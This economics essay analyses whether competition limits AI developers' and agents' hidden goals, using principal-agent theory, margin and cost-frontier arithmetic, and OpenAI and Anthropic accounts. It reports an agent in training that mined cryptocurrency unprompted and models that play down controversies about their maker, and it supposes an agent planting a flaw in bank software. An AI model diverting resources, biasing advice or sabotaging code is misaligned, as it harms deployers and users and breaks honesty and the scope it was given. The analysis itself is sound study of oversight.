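# Does market competition limit how far AI developers and AI agents can pursue hidden goals?

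## The argument that competition limits hidden goals

Firms that sell AI systems, and AI systems that work for firms, can pursue aims they do not disclose. One economic argument holds that competition limits how far they can do this. Pursuing an undisclosed aim takes money, computing capacity or staff time, so a rival that does not pursue one can charge less or deliver more, and in a competitive market customers go to the rival. The argument belongs to industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, and economists have long applied it to managers who spend their shareholders' money on themselves.

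Suppose a company sells an AI model that people use to look things up and compare products, and its answers slightly favour the interests of the company's owner. When a user asks which of four cloud services to buy, the model slightly favours the owner's service, but nothing in that one reply looks odd. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, describe a mild, related bias in which some companies' models play down controversies about their own maker. This bias is detectable only with a statistical test over many answers. A developer can also favour itself through the service it provides. *AI Neutrality* (2026) raises the possibility that a dominant provider slows its service to customers that have begun to compete with it, which is harder to detect than cutting them off.

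Suppose a firm rents graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. It gives them to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. The agent finishes the job but also uses some of the processor time for something the firm didn't request. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on building one such agent, describes an agent in training that used processors to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to, which raised operating costs.

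### Principals, agents and slack

Both examples involve delegation. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In the first example, the developer is the agent, and its customers and investors are the principals. In the coding example, the AI system is the agent and the firm that deploys it is the principal. That firm is also a customer of the developer that trained the model, so a goal the developer planted in the model can operate inside the firm.

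A principal delegates because the agent has more skill, better information or more time. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, stress that the agent can use these advantages only if it has some freedom of action, and that the same freedom causes problems when the two want different things. Removing all of the agent's discretion would prevent these problems, but it would also remove most of the reason to delegate. An agency rent is what an agent gains because the principal cannot observe everything.

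A hidden goal is an aim that a firm, manager or AI system pursues without telling those who pay for it or rely on it. Saying that a program has a goal need not imply that it has a mind. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which is rarely true of a rock and often true of a robot. The description is useful for a program that keeps using processor time for the same unrequested purpose.

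Slack is whatever a firm or agent can spend on something other than its declared task and still survive. For a firm, much of it comes from economic rent, which is the revenue left after subtracting what a well-run firm would need to cover its costs and give investors the normal return they require. If a developer has revenue of 100, a well-run firm could supply the same service for 80, and investors require a return of 10, the rent is 10. The developer could spend all 10 on a hidden goal and still cover its costs and pay its investors. If rivals then force prices down until revenue is 90, the rent disappears, though the firm may have other sources of slack, such as a backer who will accept a poor return for some years.

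An AI agent has slack in a more literal sense. If a deployer gives it 100 processor-hours for a job that needs 85, it has 15 to spare. Using them for a task the deployer did not authorize is diversion.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the bias they describe, and leave open which is right. Somebody at the company may have intended it. The company may have caused it by accident, for example by training the model on text in which employees speak well of the company. Or the model may have developed the bias itself, because protecting the developer's reputation helps protect or promote the model.

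Competitive pressure falls on different parties depending on where the hidden goal came from. A person who planted a goal knows about it, so they can compare the lost sales with what the goal is worth to them, and either weaken the goal or cover the losses with their own money. If the goal arose in training, the developer may well want to remove it but has to find it first. Until then, competition can act only on the model's results. Deployers drop a model that performs worse than its rivals, without anyone learning why it did.

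### The chain and what it assumes

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Pursuing the hidden goal uses resources.
2. The firm's or agent's costs rise, or the quality of its work falls.
3. Customers, investors or deployers notice the higher cost or the lower quality.
4. They move to a rival.
5. The firm or agent gives up the goal, or the rival takes its place.

Nobody in this chain has to discover the goal, because a customer who sees only that the bill is 8% higher than a competitor's has a reason to leave. This is a large part of the argument's appeal for AI, since nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings.

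In a simple case it is possible to write the limit down. Let *v* be what one unit of the service is worth to a customer, and *c* what it costs the firm at best practice, counting the investors' normal return. The best offer the firm can make without running at a loss leaves the customer with *v* − *c*. The best offer from its closest rival leaves the customer with *v*′ − *c*′. Now let the hidden goal add *h* to the firm's cost and take *d* off the value of the service. The firm can keep the customer only if

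*h* + *d* ≤ (*v* − *c*) − (*v*′ − *c*′).

The right-hand side is the firm's lead over its closest rival. The larger the lead, the more quality the firm can give up for a hidden goal, and a firm with no lead can give up none. The inequality also assumes that customers notice the whole loss of quality. If they notice only a share *s* of it, *s* × *d* replaces *d*, and when *s* is zero the inequality does not limit *d*.

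Each step of the argument can fail. First, a hidden goal may cost the developer nothing, or even raise its profits. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that where profit depends on exploiting personal data, as in online advertising, firms that refrain fall behind, so competition rewards conduct that customers might object to. A tilted answer also need not take more computing than a fair one. If the tilt does lose the developer money, it has to do so by lowering the quality of the product.

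A hidden goal that uses resources can make a firm less competitive in more than one way. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes how well a system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it is ready. A developer whose researchers spend six months on a hidden project may release a model that is as good and as cheap as its competitors' models, but still lose to them because it arrives late.

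This argument assumes that the diverted resources had some other use. Diverting processors that are already paid for and idle overnight costs the deployer little. The argument also assumes that rivals do not carry the same burden. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that copies of one agent, working within and across firms, may all make the same mistakes. If the copies also share a hidden goal, a deployer that compares two of them will find no difference.

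Customers can notice a shortfall only if they have a standard to compare against and quality is consistent enough for the shortfall to stand out from ordinary variation. Those conditions are hard to meet when the product is advice. Customers will switch only if a better rival exists and the gain outweighs the trouble of switching. The Centre for European Reform, writing about digital markets, warns that a firm's services can become so "sticky" that consumers rarely leave.

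The last step assumes that losing business hurts whoever is pursuing the hidden goal. A developer with a rich owner can absorb the loss, or cut customer support instead of the hidden project. An AI agent does not bear the loss itself, so competition changes its behaviour only when a deployer drops it or a developer retrains it. The pressure therefore works by market selection, in which better performers spread and worse ones disappear. Hadfield and Koh treat how market forces shape AI agents as an open question for economists.

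### Customers, capital and control

Firms compete for capital as well as customers. An investor who expects a developer to earn 6% when similar companies earn 10% will put money elsewhere or demand a larger stake for the same sum. This pressure can affect even a company with no serious competitor for its customers, but a company funded by its own profits or its founder's fortune can ignore it.

Competition for control works through ownership and the right to appoint managers. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and would earn 120 if its managers dropped a costly private project. If the stock market values it at ten times earnings, it is worth 1,000 and could be worth 1,200. A buyer who pays 1,100, replaces the managers and ends the project gains 100, minus takeover expenses. The buyer must be able to see that earnings are too low and to buy enough votes. If founders hold a majority of the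 votes, nobody can take over the company without their consent.

An AI agent faces rough counterparts of all three. Deployers choose among models, as customers choose among products. Inside a firm, managers decide how much computing capacity each agent gets, which resembles the allocation of capital. Someone also has the authority to retrain the agent or switch it off. The analogy is loose in one important respect, because the deployer may be able to switch the agent off while only the developer can change the model.

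### Why a contract cannot settle the matter

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why forbidding hidden goals in writing, without relying on competition, is not enough for either people or machines. A complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, would align the agent with the principal perfectly. But real contracts have gaps, and so do the reward functions that score an AI system's behaviour in training. The paper matches each reason for gaps in contracts with a reason for gaps in reward functions.

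| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, and side effects follow |
| Working out and drafting terms is costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| No court could verify the relevant facts | No known training method can teach what the designer wants |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
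| The parties leave disputes to a third party | Designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
| One side withholds information for advantage | Designers withhold information on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its present reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It was trained in an empty room, so when a vase stands in its way during use, it knocks the vase over, because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it. She reads an unwritten term into the contract because she knows that breaking things can lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or shame. They argue that alignment will require AI systems that can also draw on the implied terms that law and custom supply for people.

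A human contractor who rents out an employer's servers at night knows that this is wrong even if the contract doesn't mention it. A coding agent may not, and a deployer who adds a clause or an instruction against mining cryptocurrency still has to anticipate other misuses. In contracts with developers, some promises are hard to verify. A customer can hold a supplier to a price and a number of hours online, but a court would struggle to check a promise that the model's advice will be even-handed. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) adds that the usual remedies for disloyal agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at great speed and scale.

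Competition looks attractive here because a dissatisfied customer can leave without proving a breach, but it does not fully avoid the difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from contract theory showing that when a principal can measure only some of an agent's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can pull effort away from the rest. Markets can have a similar effect. If deployers choose coding agents by price and by the share of tests that the code passes, competition will put strong pressure on developers to lower prices and raise pass rates, but may do nothing to improve the code's security, which the deployers do not test.

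### Spending and harm

Competition may limit the resources a firm or agent uses for a hidden goal without limiting the damage the goal does. Damage also depends on how much harm each unit of resources causes, which the argument does not address. An agent that diverts 15 of 100 processor-hours to cryptocurrency mining deprives its deployer of those hours and creates some legal risk. An agent that writes one deliberate flaw into a bank's payment software uses only a few seconds of computing but could do far more damage. Competition might stamp out the mining, which uses much more computing, and still not prevent the flaw.

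The damage may also fall on people who are not choosing the product. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. They give the example of an engineer who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it increases political polarization, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, but the polarization is an externality, a harm to others that the operator does not bear. It does not raise the operator's costs or make the product worse for the person using it, so customers have no reason of their own to leave, and competition puts no pressure on the operator to change.

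Some harmful projects, however, are expensive. Secretly training a second large model, or running thousands of copies of an agent for months, takes so much computing capacity that the expense shows in the accounts. A tight limit on spending also limits the harm from projects like these.

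## Profit margins and outside funding as a ceiling on what a developer can sacrifice

A developer can fund a hidden goal with what customers pay above the cost of serving them, or with money from investors, lenders and donors. These two sources limit how much it can spend on the goal, and when both run out, it has to drop the goal or close. The accounts of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, give some idea of how high that limit is.

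### The ceiling

Take one period, say a quarter. Let *p* be the price of a unit of the service, *q* the number of units the developer sells, and *c*, as before, the best-practice unit cost with the normal return included. Let *F* be the outside funding that arrives during the quarter. The developer takes in *pq* + *F*, and a well-run firm would need *cq* of that to supply the same service. Spending on the hidden goal, *H*, therefore has to satisfy

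*H* ≤ (*p* − *c*)*q* + *F*.

A developer that sells 100 units at a price of 1 has revenue of 100. If producing them with best practices costs 80, it can spend at most 20 on a hidden goal, or 35 if investors put in another 15. Ordinary waste, which most firms have, reduces that amount.

The developer's price *p* is also limited by the price of its closest rival, *p*′. If *v* and *v*′ are again what the two services are worth to a customer, the customer stays only if *p* ≤ *p*′ + (*v* − *v*′). The developer can therefore charge the rival's price plus whatever its own service is worth beyond the rival's. If the rival charges 0.90 and customers value its service 0.05 less, the developer can charge 0.95, and its ceiling without outside funding falls from 20 to 15. If the rival has cut its price to its own cost, the ceiling shrinks to the developer's lead over that rival. But if the rival charges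 more than its cost, both firms have some margin to spend on hidden goals. In an industry of three or four developers with comfortable margins, all of them could fund hidden goals without losing customers to one another.

The unit cost also depends on how much the developer sells. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity* that training large models has high fixed costs, while operating agents has mostly variable ones. Suppose that 50 of the 80 in costs is fixed and the other 30 varies with use. If a fifth of the customers leave, revenue falls from 100 to 80 but costs fall only to 74. The most the developer can sacrifice then drops from 20 to 6, a fall of 70%. A developer with heavy fixed costs therefore cannot let a hidden goal drive away many customers, even if it earns a lot on each one.

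Outside funding from an investor who expects a normal return is an advance on the developer's future rents. The developer can spend all of it in a single quarter, but it doesn't raise the total the developer can sacrifice over the company's life, because later profits have to repay the investor. Only money that is never repaid raises that total, such as a founder's gift, a subsidy, or money that investors lose by misjudging the company.

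An AI agent working within a deployer's budget has the equivalent of outside funding when someone other than the deployer pays for some of its computing. Under a flat monthly subscription, the developer pays for extra computing, so the agent can waste some without raising the deployer's bill. If the deployer pays by use, the waste raises the bill.

### Why published margins misstate rent

Companies do not publish their economic rent, so outsiders have to infer it from figures that measure something else. Suppose the cost of 80 consists of 30 for running the models, 30 for research and training, 12 for overheads and 8 for the investors' normal return. Suppose also that the developer spends 15 on a hidden project and records it as research.

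| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 100 − 30 | 70% of revenue |
| Accounting profit | 100 − 30 − 45 − 12 | 13 |
| Price above marginal cost | (1.00 − 0.30) / 1.00 | 70% of price |
| Economic rent | 100 − 80 | 20 |

Gross margin overstates rent because it leaves out research and overheads, which the developer cannot do without. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% and an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The gross margin came to about $2.2 billion, but OpenAI did not have that money to spare, because the costs that gross margin leaves out were much larger.

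Accounting profit can overstate or understate a developer's rent. It includes the return that shareholders require, so a developer with a profit of 8 in this example would have no rent left. It also leaves out any money already spent on the hidden project. The profit of 13 in the table is the investors' 8 plus the 5 that the project has not yet used. To an outsider, a low profit might mean that competition is strong or that the managers have already spent the rent.

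Paper gains and losses make accounting profit even harder to interpret. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reviews the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had risen in value. Its adjusted operating income, which excludes that item and some others, including pay in shares, was $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. The adjusted figure is more informative here, but it somewhat overstates profit because paying staff in shares is a real cost to the existing owners.

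The third measure in the table is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934. With *m* for marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, the index is

*L* = (*p* − *m*) / *p*.

The Lerner index, *L*, is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 when marginal cost is very small relative to price. For a firm that maximizes profit, *L* equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the firm would lose by raising its price 1%. An index of 0.70 therefore implies that a 1% price increase would reduce sales by about 1.4%. The index measures how freely a firm can set its price but excludes fixed costs, so a developer with an index of 0.70 may still be losing money.

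### The dispute over markups

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) published the best-known estimates of markups, the amount by which prices exceed marginal cost, in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Using the accounts of listed American companies, they found that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Most of the increase came from firms whose markups were already high.

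Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred it from an input that firms can adjust quickly. If a firm minimizes its costs, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost equals its revenue divided by its spending on that input, multiplied by the percentage increase in output from using 1% more of it. Suppose revenue is 160, spending on the input is 100, and 1% more of the input raises output by 0.85%. The ratio is then 1.6 × 0.85 = 1.36, a markup of 36%.

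Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, objected to De Loecker and colleagues' use of the cost of goods sold as the input. That measure leaves out selling and administrative costs, which had become a larger share of firms' spending over the decades. When Traina counted these as variable costs too, markups rose only modestly. Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, raised a more basic objection. The method requires knowing how physical output responds to inputs, but accounts usually record only revenue, and the paper showed that substituting revenue for output does not recover the markup.

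De Loecker and colleagues also estimate average profit after overheads and the cost of capital, which is more useful for setting the ceiling. They put it at about 8% of sales in 2016, up from about 1% in 1980. A markup of 61% means that about 38% of the price is above marginal cost, but part of that covers overheads and capital, so treating it all as profit would set the ceiling nearly five times too high. The 8% figure depends on the return investors are assumed to require, and it excludes anything managers had already spent on their own aims.

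AI developers' costs are similarly hard to classify. Research is a fixed cost of any one model, but the developer has to pay for new research to build the next one. An analyst will find large rents if they treat research as a one-off expense, but may find none if they treat it as a running cost.

### Soft budget constraints

All of this depends on a firm having to stop if it cannot cover its costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could often keep going despite losses, because the state gave them subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, or let them raise their prices. He called this a soft budget constraint. In his account, it mattered most that managers expected to be rescued, because they then took less care over costs well before they needed help.

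Private investors can end up in the same position. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains this as a failure of commitment. Suppose an investor puts 10 into a project that turns out to need another 10 and will then pay back 15. The project loses 5 overall, so the investor would have refused it at the start had they known. But once the first 10 is spent, paying another 10 to get 15 is better than getting nothing. A manager who foresees this has less reason to finish the project with the first 10, and can spend some of it on something else.

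A developer that relies on outside funding can still face a hard budget constraint. An investor who backs a loss-making company because its prospects are good, and who would stop if they worsened, imposes a hard constraint over a longer period. Telling a hard constraint from a soft one requires knowing what investors would do after bad news. Some of Anthropic's investors might find it hard to stop funding it. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the holders of one class of non-voting shares as mainly business partners. A partner that also sells computing capacity to Anthropic would lose a large customer if Anthropic failed.

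### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Customers therefore paid for 48% of its $20.9 billion in adjusted costs. Those costs leave out stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). Including it lowers the customers' share to about 43%.

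In the formula, slack is the outside funding left after covering the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its necessary costs. The accounts do not separate necessary costs from other spending, so if a hidden project were already part of the $20.9 billion, it would look like any other expense.

The loss also overstates how fast OpenAI is running out of money, because some operating costs do not use cash in the same quarter. The Decoder reports that in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash, well under half its operating loss, and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. At that rate the reserve would last about five years. OpenAI can also raise more money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes a fundraising round that values the company at $1.25 trillion. At that price, new shares worth less than 1% of the company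 would cover the third quarter's adjusted loss. Shareholders would find it hard to see a hidden project costing $1 billion a year in the value of their holdings.

Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs with revenue from customers. Dina gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of its costs. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that it lost more than $8 billion on operations in 2025. The two companies' percentages are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Counting a sale in full, with the partner's share as a cost, leaves the loss in dollars unchanged but makes it a smaller percentage of revenue.

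Anthropic also has a lot of outside money. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company raised $81 billion in a share sale before its stock market debut on November 19.

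Much of this money is already committed. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. These contracts leave Anthropic less cash to spend on anything else, but if customer demand falls short of the capacity it has reserved, it will be paying for idle processors that an undisclosed project could use.

### Research budgets

Research is probably where a developer could most easily hide spending. Customers quickly notice if a model becomes slow or expensive, but skipping an experiment affects only later models. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures, reported by the Financial Times, that put research and development at about $19 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending, or 56%. Revenue that year was about $13 billion. A hidden project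 using a twentieth of the research budget would have cost almost $1 billion, or about 7% of revenue.

These figures include salaries as well as computing, so they do not show what share of computing goes to research. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, covers an earlier year. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing, including about $5 billion on research and training, and that most of the $5 billion went to work other than the final training of released models. A large share of a developer's computing can therefore go to work that customers do not see.

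Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in total on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue for the period. Diverting 1% of that spending would cost about $100 million a quarter.

### How readily customers switch

Rivals' offers limit a developer's price only if customers are willing to switch. Switching can require rewriting software, retraining staff and repeating security checks. If this costs the customer *k* per unit, the developer can charge up to *p*′ + (*v* − *v*′) + *k*, which adds *k* to its slack.

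Rivals catch up quickly on quality. The best open models that run on a consumer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. In *Anthropic* (2026), the investment-data firm PitchBook puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs do not fade in the same way. In its view, open models do not replace the integration and support that keep customers who spend more than $1 million a year. This is an analyst's judgement, and PitchBook itself treats Anthropic's hold on its customers as an assumption.

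Revenue figures are only indirect evidence of whether customers switch developers. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% in the third, after new models and what Dina calls "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to about 47% between the same two quarters. This is consistent with customers moving to the cheaper supplier. But Anthropic still added more revenue in the third quarter than OpenAI did, about $5.4 billion against $3.3 billion, so most of the growth may have come from new spending. Tully reports that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Many of these customers have had little time to become dependent on one supplier. The number of customers who left one developer for another would be better evidence, but neither company includes it in its reported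 results.

### Converting a cost handicap into time

When costs fall quickly, a firm with higher costs than its rivals resembles a firm that is slightly behind them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks and found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. If costs fall at the same rate, a developer whose costs are 20% too high has the costs that its rivals had *t* years ago, where 13^*t* = 1.2. So

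*t* = ln 1.2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.071 years,

or about 26 days. In the worked example, the developer that spends its whole 20 on the hidden goal has costs 25% above best practice, because the 20 comes on top of 80, and this makes it about 32 days late.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability falls about 75-fold a year, but that this rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

| Excess cost | 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year |
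|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| 20% | 43 days | 26 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 163 days | 99 days | 59 days |

Other estimates vary more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At those rates, a 20% handicap would equal about ten days to two months of price declines.

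These delays are short compared with the gaps between developers. By the same arithmetic, a developer that is three months ahead on cost could have costs 90% above best practice and still match its closest rival. Fast progress therefore gives a leader a lot of slack while it leads. A developer that is otherwise level with its rivals has no such slack, and it stays 26 days behind them for as long as it carries the extra cost.

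The conversion is rough, partly because it treats prices as costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. If so, costs have fallen more slowly than prices, and a 20% handicap corresponds to more than 26 days. Benchmarks also leave out some costs of real work, such as failed attempts and human checking, and these costs may be falling more slowly.

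It also assumes that the hidden goal adds a constant percentage to costs. If the goal takes resources from research, it can slow the improvement itself. A developer whose costs fall 12-fold a year while its rivals' fall 13-fold has costs about 8% higher than theirs after one year and 17% higher after two. When only one company has a capability, customers have no cheaper version to buy, and a delay loses that company the months when it could have charged the most. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices may fall fastest at the start because competition soon removes the premium a sole seller can charge.

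A developer could exceed the ceiling temporarily by neglecting its next model. In the worked example, it could stop research altogether and divert the 30 it would have spent. But the price of a fixed capability falls about 47% a quarter, so the price of its current model would drop from 1.00 to 0.53 after one quarter and to 0.28 after two. Unless the developer found cheaper ways to run the model, that price would be below the running cost of 0.30.

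### A sacrifice made in public

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first, very costly stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic openly sacrificed this time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Anthropic kept selling its current models.

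If the delay had set the whole company back six weeks, that would have been equivalent to having costs about 34% too high. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The real setback was probably smaller, since research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. That estimate does not measure lost sales, but it suggests that postponing one training run sets a developer back much less than stopping work for the same period.

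Outsiders also cannot be sure how much of the delay was a sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and a commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its processors for the later stages of training. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, and that safety problems had also forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If that is right, Anthropic gave up little of its position relative to OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

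Even a well-measured public sacrifice would be an uncertain guide to what a developer could give up in secret, because a public sacrifice can bring benefits that offset part of the loss. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. A secret project attracts neither, so a company that can give up six weeks publicly might not be able to do so secretly. A company can also choose when to announce a sacrifice, and this announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut.

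Secrecy also has advantages for a developer, because investors cannot object to spending they do not know about, and rivals cannot use it to win over customers. Anthropic's prospectus warned shareholders that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. Investors who dislike that can pay less for the shares or decline to buy them. Investors in a company with a hidden goal cannot respond to it until the company's results suffer, and a company with $100 billion in reserve could pursue the goal for years before poor results forced it to stop.

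## X-inefficiency: measuring waste against the best firms

X-inefficiency is the amount by which a firm's actual cost exceeds the lowest cost at which anyone could produce its output. A developer's slack depends on that lowest cost, which its accounts do not show. Economists usually estimate it by comparing a firm with the lowest-cost firms doing the same work. If firms in competitive industries remain far above that cost for years, competition leaves room for hidden goals. A small excess leaves little room, provided that the comparison measures all of it.

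### Leibenstein's evidence

The term comes from the economist Harvey Leibenstein. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, began with the harm that economists usually blamed on monopoly. A monopolist charges more than its costs, so some customers who would have paid those costs go without the product. As a share of national income, the loss is roughly

½ × price increase × fall in quantity × monopolized share of the economy.

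Leibenstein estimated the loss from monopoly pricing using deliberately high figures. If monopolies produce half of national output, charge 20% too much and sell 30% less as a result, the loss is ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 1.5% of national output. But monopoly prices seemed to be only about 8% too high, which reduces the loss to about 0.24%. Published estimates for the United States were even lower, at 0.07% and 0.01%.

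This formula assumes that the monopolist produces as cheaply as possible. But if a third of industries are monopolized and weak competitive pressure raises their costs by 0.3%, that alone wastes 0.1% of national income, more than either published estimate.

Leibenstein thought costs could fall by much more than 0.3%. His main evidence came from factories in Asia and the Middle East, where advisers sent by the International Labour Organization rearranged machines, changed how workers handled materials or introduced payment by results, without adding capital. Unit costs fell by 9% in a Malayan furniture factory and by 50% in a Burmese factory that moulded brake shoes, and reductions above 25% were common. He also cited two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For many years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers began to improve the less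 productive one with the same workforce.

Factories that let advisers in may not be typical, and Leibenstein acknowledged he had not shown that they were. But the savings were so large that if the whole economy achieved even a small fraction of them, the gain would exceed the estimated losses from monopoly pricing. In a later note, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Leibenstein put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the loss from misallocation.

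He gave four reasons why firms do not minimize their costs. Employment contracts leave much of a worker's effort unspecified. Some inputs, such as managers' knowledge, have no well-organized market. Firms do not know exactly how much they could produce from a given set of inputs. Competing firms, uncertain about one another, tacitly cooperate and copy each other's techniques. The first and third reasons apply readily to an AI agent. A deployer can buy 100 processor-hours, but the purchase does not determine how well the agent uses them. For a new task, nobody may know how many hours the agent needs.

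When advisers returned to some of the factories in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the managers had gone back to the old methods. These managers had seen the better methods work, so ignorance does not easily explain why they dropped them.

### Stigler's reply

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that apparent waste may be output the analyst does not count. If workers slow down, the firm's recorded output falls, but the workers get more rest, which they value. On this view, a manager who returns to the old methods has given up some profit for a quieter life. Stigler attributed other differences between firms to differences in knowledge, which costs money to acquire. In *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Leibenstein summarized the criticism as the claim that X-efficiency was an illusion and really a matter of ignorance.

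Stigler's reply is hard to test, because an analyst can explain any shortfall by supposing that somebody wanted something else. In *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz* (2012), Frantz agreed with Michael Perelman, the historian of the dispute, that Stigler offered no evidence against X-inefficiency. Frantz counted more than 100 studies from 1997 to 2011 with results consistent with it. But a study that finds a cost gap does not settle the dispute, because Stigler could accept the gap and still say that the extra spending bought something somebody wanted.

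Stigler's reply applies particularly well to hidden goals. If a developer spends 10 on a secret project, the money produces something that somebody at the company wants, but it is waste to the customers who pay for it. Measured X-inefficiency therefore mixes mistakes and idleness with deliberate spending, including managers' spending on their own aims.

A firm that wastes 10 by mistake gains when a consultant points it out, but a firm that spends 10 on a hidden goal already knows about it and may cut almost everything else first. If competition reduces an industry's average waste from 20 to 12, firms may have only corrected mistakes and left the hidden spending unchanged.

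### Drawing the frontier through the best firms

A cost frontier gives the lowest cost of producing each level of output, as far as an analyst can infer it from the firms in the data. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) draws the frontier through the best of those firms. Leibenstein and Maital (1992), in *Empirical Estimation and Partitioning of X-Inefficiency*, proposed using it to measure X-inefficiency. Take three firms that make the same product:

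| Firm | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 |
| B | 150 | 115 |
| C | 100 | 100 |

The analyst compares firm C with the cheapest mix of firms that produces at least as much as C. Half of A plus half of B produces 100 and costs 80, so C's efficiency is 80/100, or 0.80. No mix can match the output of A or B at a lower cost, so each scores 1.

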